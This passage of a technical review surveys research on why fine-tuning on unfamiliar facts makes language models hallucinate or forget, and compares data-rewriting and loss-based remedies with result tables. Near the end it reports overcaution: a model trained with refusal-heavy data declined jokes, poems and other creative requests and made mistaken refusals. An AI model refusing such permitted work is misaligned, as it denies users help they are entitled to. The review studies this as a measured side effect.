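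Frequency shock could explain part of what Gekhman and colleagues saw. They balanced question types across their training sets, but not how common the individual answers were, and obscure facts often have uncommon answers.

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught new facts to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They asked the model 21,036 questions with ten prompts each. After training on ten new facts, it gave fewer than half as many different answers as before, and one of them, the French town of Alençon, came up 9,393 times. With 100 new facts the variety of answers recovered, so this collapse seems to be a risk mainly for very small training sets. The original model had also declined to answer 15% of the questions, but after training on ten or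 more new facts it declined almost none.

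## Why learning unknown facts makes a model less accurate

Researchers have offered three explanations for this loss of accuracy. Training on unfamiliar facts may teach a model a default guess, which it then gives whenever it doesn't know the answer. It may teach the model to ignore the person or thing a question is about and answer from the wording alone. The new facts may also overwrite similar old ones in the model's weights. A default guess should affect only questions the model can't answer anyway, but the other two effects should also make it get questions wrong that it could previously answer.

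### A learned default guess

A model can lower its training loss on questions it can't answer without learning any of the answers. It only has to learn what the answers to such questions usually look like. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

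Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, each with a question $x_i$ and a target $s_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. $P$ is a probability distribution over answers, and it is the same for every question because $x_i$ does not appear inside the loss. In SFT, the distribution with the lowest loss matches how often each target occurs. If half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions have the target B and half have C, a model that gives each of these letters 50% has an average loss of 0.69. Giving all four letters equal probability would result in a loss of 1.39. The hypothesis is that a model learns this lowest-loss distribution during fine-tuning and answers from it when a new question is unfamiliar.

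Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They called a question unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. They fine-tuned one model on questions whose target letters were spread evenly over A to D. For a second model, they kept the even spread for familiar questions but used only B and C as targets for unfamiliar ones. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

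The next experiment used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. A question counted as unfamiliar if more than 6 of the base model's 12 sampled answers were wrong. The three training sets differed only in which questions had "I don't know" as the target answer.

| Training targets | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | More and more wrong answers |
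| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more abstentions |
| Equally many "I don't know" targets, placed at random | No change in how often the model abstained |

The third set, the control, contained as many abstentions as the second, but the model trained on it did not abstain more when it lacked the answer. The result therefore depended on which questions had an abstention as the target, not on the number of abstentions.

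The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning, where the scoring rule determines the best default response. If a correct answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 3, a random guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and abstained when abstaining scored 0. Reward models also acquire defaults, and Kang and colleagues used this to build reward models that give unfamiliar claims low scores.

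These experiments are good evidence for Schulman's worry that training on correct answers to unfamiliar questions can teach a model to make up answers. They don't explain why a model would forget what it knew, since the trained models still did well on familiar questions. Kang and colleagues also leave open what happens with partly familiar questions, which are common in practice.

### Ignoring the subject

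A model can answer the question "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" in two ways. It can use the name to recall the fact, if it has stored it, or it can use the word "occupation" to make a plausible guess, such as "actor". *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) argues that fine-tuning on little-known facts makes the model more likely to guess, even if every fact is true and the model saw all of them in pre-training.

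Their theory concerns attention, the part of a transformer (the type of network behind these language models) that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. They analyse a one-layer transformer and define a fact's salience as how strongly the subject alone points to the correct answer. When the model trains on a high-salience fact, the subject predicts the answer better than the question's wording does, so the update moves attention towards the subject. If the fact has low salience, the wording predicts the answer better and attention moves away from the subject. All questions about occupations share the same wording, so each update changes how the model handles all of them.

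The facts remain in the weights, but the model may no longer use them. In the one-layer model, a fact with half the salience requires twice as much attention on its subject to produce the right answer, so the model should get obscure facts wrong first.

To test this on a real model, Ghosal and colleagues took questions about countries, sports and occupations from PopQA and kept only those whose answer was the most common of its type (USA, soccer or actor). They split these by the popularity of the subject. For example, Vanessa Angel went into the popular half and Edwin Wallock into the obscure half. The two training sets had the same questions and answers apart from the names. The test questions all had other answers, so a model that had only learned to reply "actor" would get them wrong. Accuracy was 20.1% without fine-tuning, 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training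 on obscure ones. The two trained models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, but the model trained on popular subjects was more accurate on less popular ones, as the theory predicts. That model also attended more to the subject's name.

Across three larger datasets and two 7B models, models trained on the lesser-known half of the data were 5–10% less accurate than those trained on the better-known half. On history questions from MMLU, for instance, Llama 2 7B scored 61.4% after training on the better-known half, 58.8% after training on everything and 55.6% after training on the lesser-known half. On the other two datasets, models trained on a random half did almost as well as those trained on the better-known half, which suggests that a fair number of well-known examples can offset the damage from obscure ones.

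This seems to conflict with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that the best-known facts alone are not the best training data. Part of the difference comes from how finely the two groups sorted their facts. The more popular half of a dataset probably includes many facts that a 7B model recalls only some of the time, whereas the HighlyKnown category excluded such facts.

Ghosal and colleagues' theory implies that training on well-known facts is better even for questions about obscure ones, but the detailed results of Ye and colleagues contradict this. They tested Llama 3 8B on facts that the base model had completed correctly at least once but no more than a quarter of the time. Accuracy on these facts was 24.3% after training on the best-known facts and 40.1% after training on other facts in the same range. On topics absent from the training data, the figures were 17.7% and 23.9%. Ghosal and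 colleagues may be right about why very obscure examples do harm, but their theory doesn't account for how much a model gains from training on facts it partly knows.

In experiments with invented people, Dang and colleagues found that the model's attention to the person's name fell along with its accuracy as they replaced more of the training facts of one type with new ones. They then added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its value before training, which substantially reduced the errors on that type of fact. On real-world questions, the penalty also reduced errors, but attention to the name fell further than it had without the penalty. Loss of attention to the name therefore can't be the whole explanation.

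Their results on how the damage spreads fit the theory better. After training a model on a reasoning task with new facts, they tested it on variants of that task. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on variants with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on variants with the same meaning in different words. We would expect this difference if the harm comes from changes in how the model handles the words that questions share.

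### Interference between similar facts

The attention explanation fits less well with the results of *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), in which Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on invented biographies of 64,000 people. When they fine-tuned it on biographies of new people, its accuracy on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the original biographies back into the training data reduced the final loss of accuracy but did not prevent the initial drop.

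The model's attention patterns hardly changed during this collapse. Training on obscure facts did not do similar harm when those facts had appeared in pre-training. In a version with 128,000 people, most of whom appeared rarely in pre-training, the model could recall roughly half of the facts about the rare ones. Fine-tuning on those people raised this to nearly 70% without a sudden drop. The comparison with Ghosal and colleagues is not exact, because this model was still trained on the same kind of biography, while theirs had to learn a new question format. Still, attention can't be necessary for the collapse, because Zucchet and colleagues reproduced it in a tiny network without attention, which had learned 8,192 random input-output pairs and then had to learn new ones.

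Another of their results does not fit the default-guess hypothesis. When the transformer predicted facts about people who were not in its training data, it did not guess based on how common each answer was. It made confident wrong predictions, starting at about the time it began learning facts about individuals. But this happened during pre-training, when the model eventually learned about nearly everyone in its data, so training may have done little to teach it a default for unfamiliar people.

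If new facts damage old ones directly, the damage should depend on how similar the new facts are to the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching Qwen 2.5 1.5B which countries various invented places are in. Some places had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million new facts, its accuracy on known facts about real places fell from its peak by 39 points for the realistic names and by 0–4 points for the random identifiers. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented names or random labels made almost no difference.

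This is strong evidence that the model did not simply run out of space, because a million facts about random identifiers also take up space. Nor did it lose its old facts merely because training rewarded it for answering unfamiliar questions, since both training sets did that equally. This result is compatible with that of Kang and colleagues, who measured what a model does with questions it can't answer, while Kaplan and colleagues measured what happens to answers it already had. The same training set may teach a model to guess about places it doesn't know and also make it forget facts it knew, such as where Milan is.

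In a second test, Kaplan and colleagues made the names less realistic by replacing one or two of their tokens with random ones. For each kind of name, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the names were to those of real cities, then trained the model on 10,000 facts.

| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities before training | Points lost on known facts |
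|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The more a new name resembled real ones to the model, the more the model forgot. Its representations of real places also shifted during training. They moved by about 5% in the first epoch, as the model learned the question format, whether the new places had realistic names or random identifiers. The shift then stayed at about 5% with random identifiers but grew to 11% with realistic names.

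### A simple model of memory

To explain why overlap matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the network as a memory that pairs each subject with an answer. A vector $k_x$ represents the subject $x$, a vector $u_y$ represents the answer $y$, and $f(x)$ is the answer stored for $x$. The memory and the score it gives to each possible answer are

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)} k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

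The model replies with the highest-scoring answer. Now suppose it takes one training step on a new fact with subject $j$ and answer $a$. For an old subject $h$, the score of any answer $y$ changes by roughly

$$\delta_y(h) = \eta \, \langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The first product measures how strongly the step favours the answer $y$. The second measures the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena, but also for Milan, because the vectors for Bergadena and Milan are similar. The model forgets where Milan is once the score of "Greece" overtakes that of "Italy". With a random identifier, the push towards "Greece" is just as strong but hardly reaches Milan.

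The model also implies that facts whose correct answer only narrowly leads the next-best answer should be lost first. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell more on MaybeKnown facts than on HighlyKnown ones.

After a model learns many new facts, the predicted damage to an old fact depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. Kaplan and colleagues use this formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, and it fails in one comparison if the similarities in the table are used as the overlap. A million random identifiers give about 1,000,000 × 0.45² ≈ 200,000, while 10,000 name-like names give about 10,000 × 0.71² ≈ 5,000. The random identifiers should do more harm, but the model lost at most 4 points with them and 10.3 with the name-like names. The measured similarity probably includes features that nearly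 all subjects share and that do little damage. The formula's derivation also assumes that the subject vectors stay fixed, but they moved in the experiment. The formula is useful for understanding how a new fact can damage an old one, but not for calculating how many facts a training set will destroy.

### Two ways to reduce the damage

If the harm comes from writing new facts into the weights, a developer can either prevent the model from learning them or protect the old facts while it learns. Kaplan and colleagues tried both on the even mixture of known and unknown facts that had lowered Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points.

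To prevent learning, they trained only the attention layers and froze the rest, including the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of a model's factual knowledge. To protect old facts, they used self-distillation. They first trained the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained on the full mixture with an extra term in the loss:

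$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. The second, weighted by $\lambda$ (set to 1), grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy.

| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
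| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, without the unknown facts | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation cut the accuracy loss from about 15 points to 2 while the model learned nearly as many new facts. It worked about as well on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The result for feed-forward layers is also the clearest evidence against the attention explanation in this setting, because the full loss occurred with the attention weights frozen. However, half of the examples were well-known facts, which would have offset most of the harm to attention if Ghosal and colleagues' explanation is right. Dang and colleagues saw severe losses after only three epochs when all facts of one type were new. Attention may matter more in that case, while interference may matter more when a model trains for a long time on a mixture of known and new facts.

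Methods that restrict how far the weights can move did much worse than self-distillation. The best of them, LoRA, left accuracy on known facts at 83.4%. Limiting the size of the changes doesn't help much if small changes can push "Greece" above "Italy". Kaplan and colleagues found that applying the extra loss term to just the 76 tokens to which the frozen copy assigned the highest probabilities gave nearly the same protection, whereas applying it to 76 random tokens gave none. The benefit seems to come from preserving the probabilities of the plausible rival answers.

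Training only the attention layers is simpler, but the evidence for it is less consistent. Kaplan and colleagues write in an appendix that training the whole attention block was not enough to prevent forgetting, and that only training a single part of it worked. That claim contradicts their figures for the 1.5B model, so the method needs testing on each model before use.

They also tested both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers that include facts only incidentally. A judge model compared the trained models' answers with reference answers, and a separate test covered facts that the base model knew well.

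| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Answers preferred to the reference | Accuracy on known facts at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

The results are in the expected direction, but the factual test had only 229 questions, and ordinary SFT ended just six correct answers below the base model. Ordinary SFT had reached 86.9% after the third of five epochs, higher than either remedy reached at any point. Stopping there would have avoided the drop in accuracy without a new method, as early stopping did in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. Self-distillation is more useful when the developer wants the model to learn the new facts.

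### Lost facts or failed recall

A model that answers incorrectly after fine-tuning may still store the correct fact. Ghosal and colleagues theorize that the fact remains in the weights, and Kaplan and colleagues accept that interference may damage recall without erasing what the model stored. The best evidence comes from runs in which Dang and colleagues placed a few familiar facts at the end of training. Accuracy recovered on facts about people whom the fine-tuning data never mentioned, and even on types of fact that the final portion left out. The model could not have relearned those facts from the data, so it must still have had them.

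Zucchet and colleagues' results suggest that learning unknown facts can also damage stored knowledge. They tested their model on the same kind of biography it had read in pre-training, where recall should be easiest. Its accuracy still collapsed, though it retained some knowledge.

This distinction determines what fine-tuning could improve. Calderon and colleagues found that failed recall accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on their Wikipedia facts, and for a larger share of errors in stronger models. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored but could not recall 11–12% of the facts.

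Recall has the most room for improvement on obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. Without reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Models also did worse when a question reversed the order in which the text gave the fact, although they could usually pick the right answer from a list.

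Gemma 3 1B had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27B version, so small models like those used in most fine-tuning experiments do lack many facts. Teaching them more could help, but interference damages what they already know unless the training protects it. Large models may also have stored fewer facts about less well-documented subjects, such as a company's internal procedures, than the results on Wikipedia suggest.

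Calderon and colleagues show how much recall could improve, but their gains came from letting models reason before answering, so they don't show that fine-tuning can achieve the same improvement. The closest evidence for fine-tuning comes from Gekhman and colleagues, who improved performance on half-known facts by training on MaybeKnown examples. A model cannot recall facts it has never stored. For those facts, fine-tuning that adds no knowledge can at most teach the model to abstain by default instead of inventing an answer.

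## Fitting supervised answers to what the model knows

If training on facts the model doesn't know does harm, developers can try to leave those facts out. With short questions, they only have to choose which examples to use, as Gekhman and colleagues did. Long answers are harder because one paragraph can mix known and unknown claims. Either the base model has to write the answer itself, or someone has to remove what the model doesn't know from a human answer.

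### Accurate answers that made a model less accurate

The case for self-written answers comes from a pilot study that Lin and colleagues ran before building FLAME. They wanted training biographies that were more accurate than Llama-2 7B could write from memory, so they gave the base model ten retrieved Wikipedia passages. For comparison, the same model wrote biographies without passages. In both conditions, it wrote ten biographies for each of 495 people, with five examples in the prompt to show the format. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and tested both copies on 183 other people, without passages.

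They also tried both kinds of biography in DPO. In one run, they paired up the model's own biographies and preferred the one with the higher FActScore in each pair. In the other, they preferred the retrieval-assisted biographies to the ones written from memory.

| Llama-2 7B | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
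| Base model, with retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-assisted biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on pairs of its own biographies | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring retrieval-assisted biographies | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The retrieval-assisted biographies were much more accurate, but training on them produced the less accurate model with both SFT and DPO. The SFT result is weak evidence by itself, since the gap is only 2.2 points on 183 people, but the DPO gap is 18 points. DPO strengthens whatever distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one, and here that was probably detail the model could not have supplied from memory. Without the retrieved passages, a model can imitate such detail only by making it up, which would explain the 34.9 false claims.

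The two DPO runs also differed in that a fact-checker chose the preferred answers in only one, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of unknown facts. It does show that accurate preferred answers are not enough. Only DPO on the model's own biographies produced more correct claims and fewer false ones than the base model in the study.

### Self-written answers for factual requests only

Outside biographies, self-written answers have a drawback because base models are bad at following instructions, and human answers help teach them to do it. FLAME's SFT stage therefore uses both. Lin and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model whether each of 3,200 requests needed factual knowledge from Wikipedia. The 2,187 that did not, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, kept their human answers. For each of the other 1,013, such as "Please give me a brief history of coffee", the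 base model wrote ten answers, with the five most similar requests and their human answers as examples in the prompt.

| Training answers for Llama-2 70B | Preferred to the model trained on human answers | FActScore on biographies | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human throughout | – | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Self-written throughout | 48.1% | 48.5 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| Self-written for factual requests only | 51.2% | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

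The mixed set removed about seven false claims and about one correct claim per biography. The differences in helpfulness may be noise, since the standard error of a win rate on 805 requests is nearly two points. Sorting the requests seems to help a little. When Lin and colleagues mixed human and self-written answers for every request, the model scored 48.4 on biographies and won 47.6% of the comparisons.

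The gains were smaller on other factual requests. FActScore rose from 38.6 to 41.4 on the fact-seeking part of the general test and stayed at about 54 on a third set of 141 requests. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt all of FLAME, including its preference stage, and got a higher biography score than the published one (54.2 instead of 47.9) but a much lower win rate (37.7% instead of 51.2%).

FLAME treats everything the base model writes as something it knows, even though nearly half of the claims in biographies written by the 70B base model were false. FLAME also discards the human answer, including any parts the model did know.

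### Removing claims the model is unsure of

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, kept the human answers and cut them down instead. Their method, UNIT, splits each answer into atomic claims and estimates how unsure the base model is of each one. At every token $x_t$ of a claim, it looks at the tokens to which the model gives the highest probabilities. A second model sorts these alternatives into a set $M_t$ that would keep the meaning, a set $C_t$ that would contradict it, and the rest, which the method ignores. The uncertainty $U$ of the claim is then

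$$U = 1 - \prod_t \frac{\sum_{v \in M_t} P(v)}{\sum_{v \in M_t \cup C_t} P(v)}$$

Suppose an answer puts the population of Paris at 2 million, and the model gives "2" a probability of 0.5, "two" 0.1, "3" 0.3 and "about" 0.1. "Two" means the same as "2", "3" contradicts it, and "about" does neither, so the fraction is (0.5 + 0.1)/(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3), or 0.67. If the fraction is 1 for each of the claim's other tokens, $U$ is 0.33. The method is meant to measure uncertainty about the fact, not about how to word it.

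UNIT marks the most uncertain quarter of claims in the dataset as unfamiliar. A language model then rewrites each answer using only the remaining claims, or replaces it with an apology if none remain. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an answer about Paris keeps the claims that it is the capital and has the Eiffel Tower but drops the claim about its population. A variant of the method keeps the full answer and adds a list of the uncertain claims.

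Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on different amounts of human-written answers from seven specialist fields, with and without a general instruction set. Cutting unfamiliar claims from the training answers raised the share of true claims in the models' output in all 32 comparisons. When the models were trained on all the specialist answers without the general instruction set, the cuts raised Llama's score on biographies from 50.2 to 70.5 and Qwen's from 49.6 to 54.4. GPT-4o, instructed to ignore whether the answers were true, rated Llama's answers less informative after the cuts in all 16 comparisons, but Qwen's more informative in 11 of 16.

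The method removes a quarter of the claims whether the model knows nearly all of them or only half. That may be why Llama gained more, since a weaker model probably knew fewer of the claims that were removed. The uncertainty measure also fails on reasoning, because a model that makes a mistake in one step can have low uncertainty about a next step that follows from the mistake. Wu and colleagues therefore applied the measure only to requests for information.

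### Checking the model's answers, or testing its recall

Becker and colleagues developed one method from each starting point. Evidence Rewrite begins like FLAME, with the base model's own answer to each factual request. The base model expands this answer, because the later rewriting will shorten it. A language model then checks every claim against Wikipedia, and a rewriter builds the training answer from the supported claims. If too little is left, the training answer becomes a refusal.

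Like UNIT, Recall Rewrite starts with the human answer, but it tests the base model's knowledge by asking it questions. GPT-5-mini splits the answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions or conclusions drawn from the prompt. For each remaining claim, GPT-5-mini writes five questions, and the base model answers each twice. GPT-5-mini then judges whether each of the ten replies states the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.

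Let $e_j$ be the number of replies to question $j$ that state the claim, and $d_j$ the number that contradict it. The claim counts as known if

$$|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}| \ge 2 \quad \text{and} \quad |\{j : d_j \ge 1\}| \le 2$$

At least two questions must elicit the claim, because a single question might reveal the answer. Up to two questions may elicit a contradiction, because some questions are vague enough to have several right answers.

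One of the human answers explains what dark matter is and adds that it makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen 3 4B gives 27% in all ten of its replies to five differently worded questions about this percentage. None of the questions brings out the claim and all five produce a contradiction, so the claim fails both conditions. The answer's seven other knowledge claims pass easily, each appearing in at least eight of ten replies. The rewriter deletes the sentence with the 85% figure and leaves the rest unchanged.

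The deleted claim was true. The model had confused it with dark matter's share of all mass and energy, which is 27%. Recall Rewrite removes claims the model can't recall, whether or not they are correct.

Its thresholds can also remove correct claims. Another answer says that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the ten replies gave the right year, but the method removed the claim because replies to three of the questions named the wrong city, one more than the limit. It kept a nearly identical claim because the questions for that claim happened to mention Kraków as the old capital. For Qwen, 19% of the removed claims had no contradicting replies. They failed only because the judge counted too few replies as stating them, sometimes because it was strict about wording.

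The method turned 302 of the 3,467 human answers into refusals. Some of these refusals were sensible. When asked which song contained certain lyrics, the base model named a U2 song all ten times, but the human answer was "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, so the rewriter replaced it with a statement that there was not enough information. Other refusals were mistakes by the rewriter. In 114 cases it refused although no more than a quarter of the knowledge claims had been removed, including 7 cases in which none had been. In one of those 7, the question was a logic puzzle about whether someone who had eaten no food could have eaten pizza.

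The whole set cost $44 in GPT-5-mini fees. At that rate, a million prompts would cost about $13,000, plus the cost of running the base model. That is not much for a large developer, although Becker and colleagues regard the number of steps as an obstacle to using the method at scale.

### Comparing the methods

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on the same Open Assistant requests with each kind of answer, then had every model write 500 biographies. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from the published precision.

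| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (plain SFT) | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

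FLAME did no better than plain SFT here, and on WildHalu it did slightly worse, with a precision of 73.0% against 76.6%. The problem is probably the unchecked errors in the model's self-written text, because Evidence Rewrite starts from the same kind of text and does better on both tests. The original FLAME experiment used a model more than fifteen times larger, which may have written text with fewer errors to copy.

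Recall Rewrite's FActScore of 76.4 comes mostly from its 252 refusals, which again count as fully supported and contribute 25,200 of the 38,200 total points. The 248 biographies that the model wrote average 52.4. If each refusal counted as zero, Recall Rewrite would score 26.0, below the 33.3 of plain SFT.

Precision, which excludes refusals, rises by 20 points, but this overstates the improvement because the model wrote mostly about people it knew better. On the 248 people both models wrote about, Becker and colleagues found that plain SFT produced 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, while Recall Rewrite produced 10.3 and 8.0. Precision on these people rose by about 8 points, from about 48.5% to 56.3%, while the number of true claims fell by 30%.

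The Recall Rewrite model mostly declined to write about people whom plain SFT described inaccurately. For 224 of the 252 people it declined to write about, fewer than 40% of plain SFT's claims were true. One was Maja Jager, a Danish archer, whom plain SFT described as a Swedish singer who had competed at Eurovision. The published figures imply that most of the benefit came from these refusals, which avoided about 5,100 false claims and lost about 1,400 true ones. The shorter biographies avoided about 1,900 false claims and lost about 1,100 true ones.

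UNIT comes closer to a strict improvement in Tian and colleagues' sense. Compared with plain SFT, it made about 2,900 fewer unsupported claims in biographies and only 18 fewer supported ones. On WildHalu, it made more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones. Recall Rewrite's lead over UNIT also depends on how many refusals its training data contain. When Becker and colleagues limited them to 100, the model refused to write 66 biographies instead of 252. Its precision was 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's, and it made 2,989 supported claims compared with UNIT's 5,043. A stricter test of recall, which required three questions with both replies stating the claim, raised precision back to 49.8%.

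The refusals also spread to requests that need no facts. The Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. Its training data included a refusal to tell a funny joke. These refusals explain its entire loss on that test, and its average over four general tests was only 0.9 points below plain SFT's. On questions about made-up concepts, it refused 66% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 44% for plain SFT, but a larger share of its refusals were mistaken (29% compared with 21%).

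Becker and colleagues repeated the comparison between Recall Rewrite and plain SFT on OLMo 3 7B. Recall Rewrite raised precision on biographies from 37.3% to 47.3%, with 120 refusals, but reduced the number of supported claims from 5,347 to 3,730.

### Changing only the share of known claims

These methods change several things at once, including the length of the answers and the number of refusals. Becker and colleagues therefore built three training sets, each with the same prompts, 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed only in the knowledge claims their answers kept, which were all known, half known and half unknown, or all unknown.

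| Known share of knowledge claims | Claims per training answer | Refusals on 500 biographies | Supported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The all-known set gave the most precise model, and its training answers were the longest, so short answers can't explain the result. But precision did not fall steadily as the share of unknown claims rose. It was almost the same with 50% known claims as with none, and both models were slightly more precise than plain SFT (36.0%), although 79% of the knowledge claims in plain SFT's training answers were known. Plain SFT used more prompts and longer answers, so that comparison is rough. Still, the results don't show that each additional unknown claim in a training set lowers precision.

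All three sets contained the same number of refusals, yet one model declined to write 214 biographies and another declined 4. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a model learns when to abstain based on which training questions are paired with an abstention. The all-known set trains the model to answer where it has the knowledge and to refuse where it often lacks it. The other two sets also train it to give confident answers full of facts it can't recall, so a lack of knowledge no longer predicts a refusal. Part of the rise in precision must again come from writing about fewer obscure people.

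### Changing the loss instead of the answers

*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) leaves the training answers unchanged but trains the model to imitate doubtful new facts less strongly. Kaplan and colleagues also left the answers unchanged, but used self-distillation to protect facts the model already knew.

PRISM first marks the parts of each answer that state facts and gives every sentence a risk score from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported). A sentence that relies on an earlier, riskier one takes over the higher score. Training then adds a penalty to the ordinary SFT loss:

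$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{N_{\text{fact}}} \sum_t \alpha_t \left[-\log(1 - p_t)\right]$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the target token, $N_{\text{fact}}$ is the number of tokens in the factual parts, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The weight $\alpha_t$ equals the risk score if the token passes two checks, and zero otherwise. The SFT loss pushes $p_t$ towards 1 and the penalty lowers it, so the model still learns the target but with less confidence. If a third of all tokens are factual, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the risk score is 0.3, the loss and the penalty balance when $p_t$ is about 0.92.

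The penalty applies only if the target token is already the model's first choice and would remain so after a hypothetical cut. This cut multiplies the target's probability by one minus the risk and shares the difference among the other tokens. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.8 and its nearest rival 0.15. With a risk of 0.3, the cut would leave them at 0.56 and 0.33, so the penalty applies. With a risk of 0.8, it would leave them at 0.16 and 0.63, so there is no penalty. Xu and colleagues added the second condition to avoid pushing the model towards an unvetted answer. However, it means the penalty often doesn't apply to the riskiest facts, and never applies to a fact with a risk of 1.

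Xu and colleagues compared PRISM with plain SFT and with NOVA, which drops whole training examples instead of single claims. NOVA samples ten answers to each request and keeps examples whose target agrees with the model's usual answer. The scores are averages over three factual tests.

| Base model | Plain SFT | NOVA | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 74.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.0 | 74.9 | 75.7 |
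| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 67.2 | 72.9 |

PRISM's gains over plain SFT are small, from 0.5 to 2.8 points, and depend on the penalty strength $\lambda$. On Qwen3 4B, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 gave the 74.5 in the table, but 0.01 and 0.5 both scored slightly lower than plain SFT, and 1.0 gave 74.1. This uneven pattern suggests that chance accounts for some of the difference.

The tests also measure something different from the biographies. In two of them, the models answered trivia questions with five retrieved passages in the prompt, and the third checks whether an answer agrees with a supplied text. PRISM may therefore help a model stick to the text it is given, but these scores can't show whether the model makes fewer false claims from memory.

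## Teaching a model to say it does not know

The rewriting methods and PRISM change which facts a model learns to state, but Becker and colleagues got most of their benefit from prompts their model declined to answer. Abstention training aims for this behavior directly by teaching a model to answer when it is probably right and otherwise say that it doesn't know.

### When guessing pays

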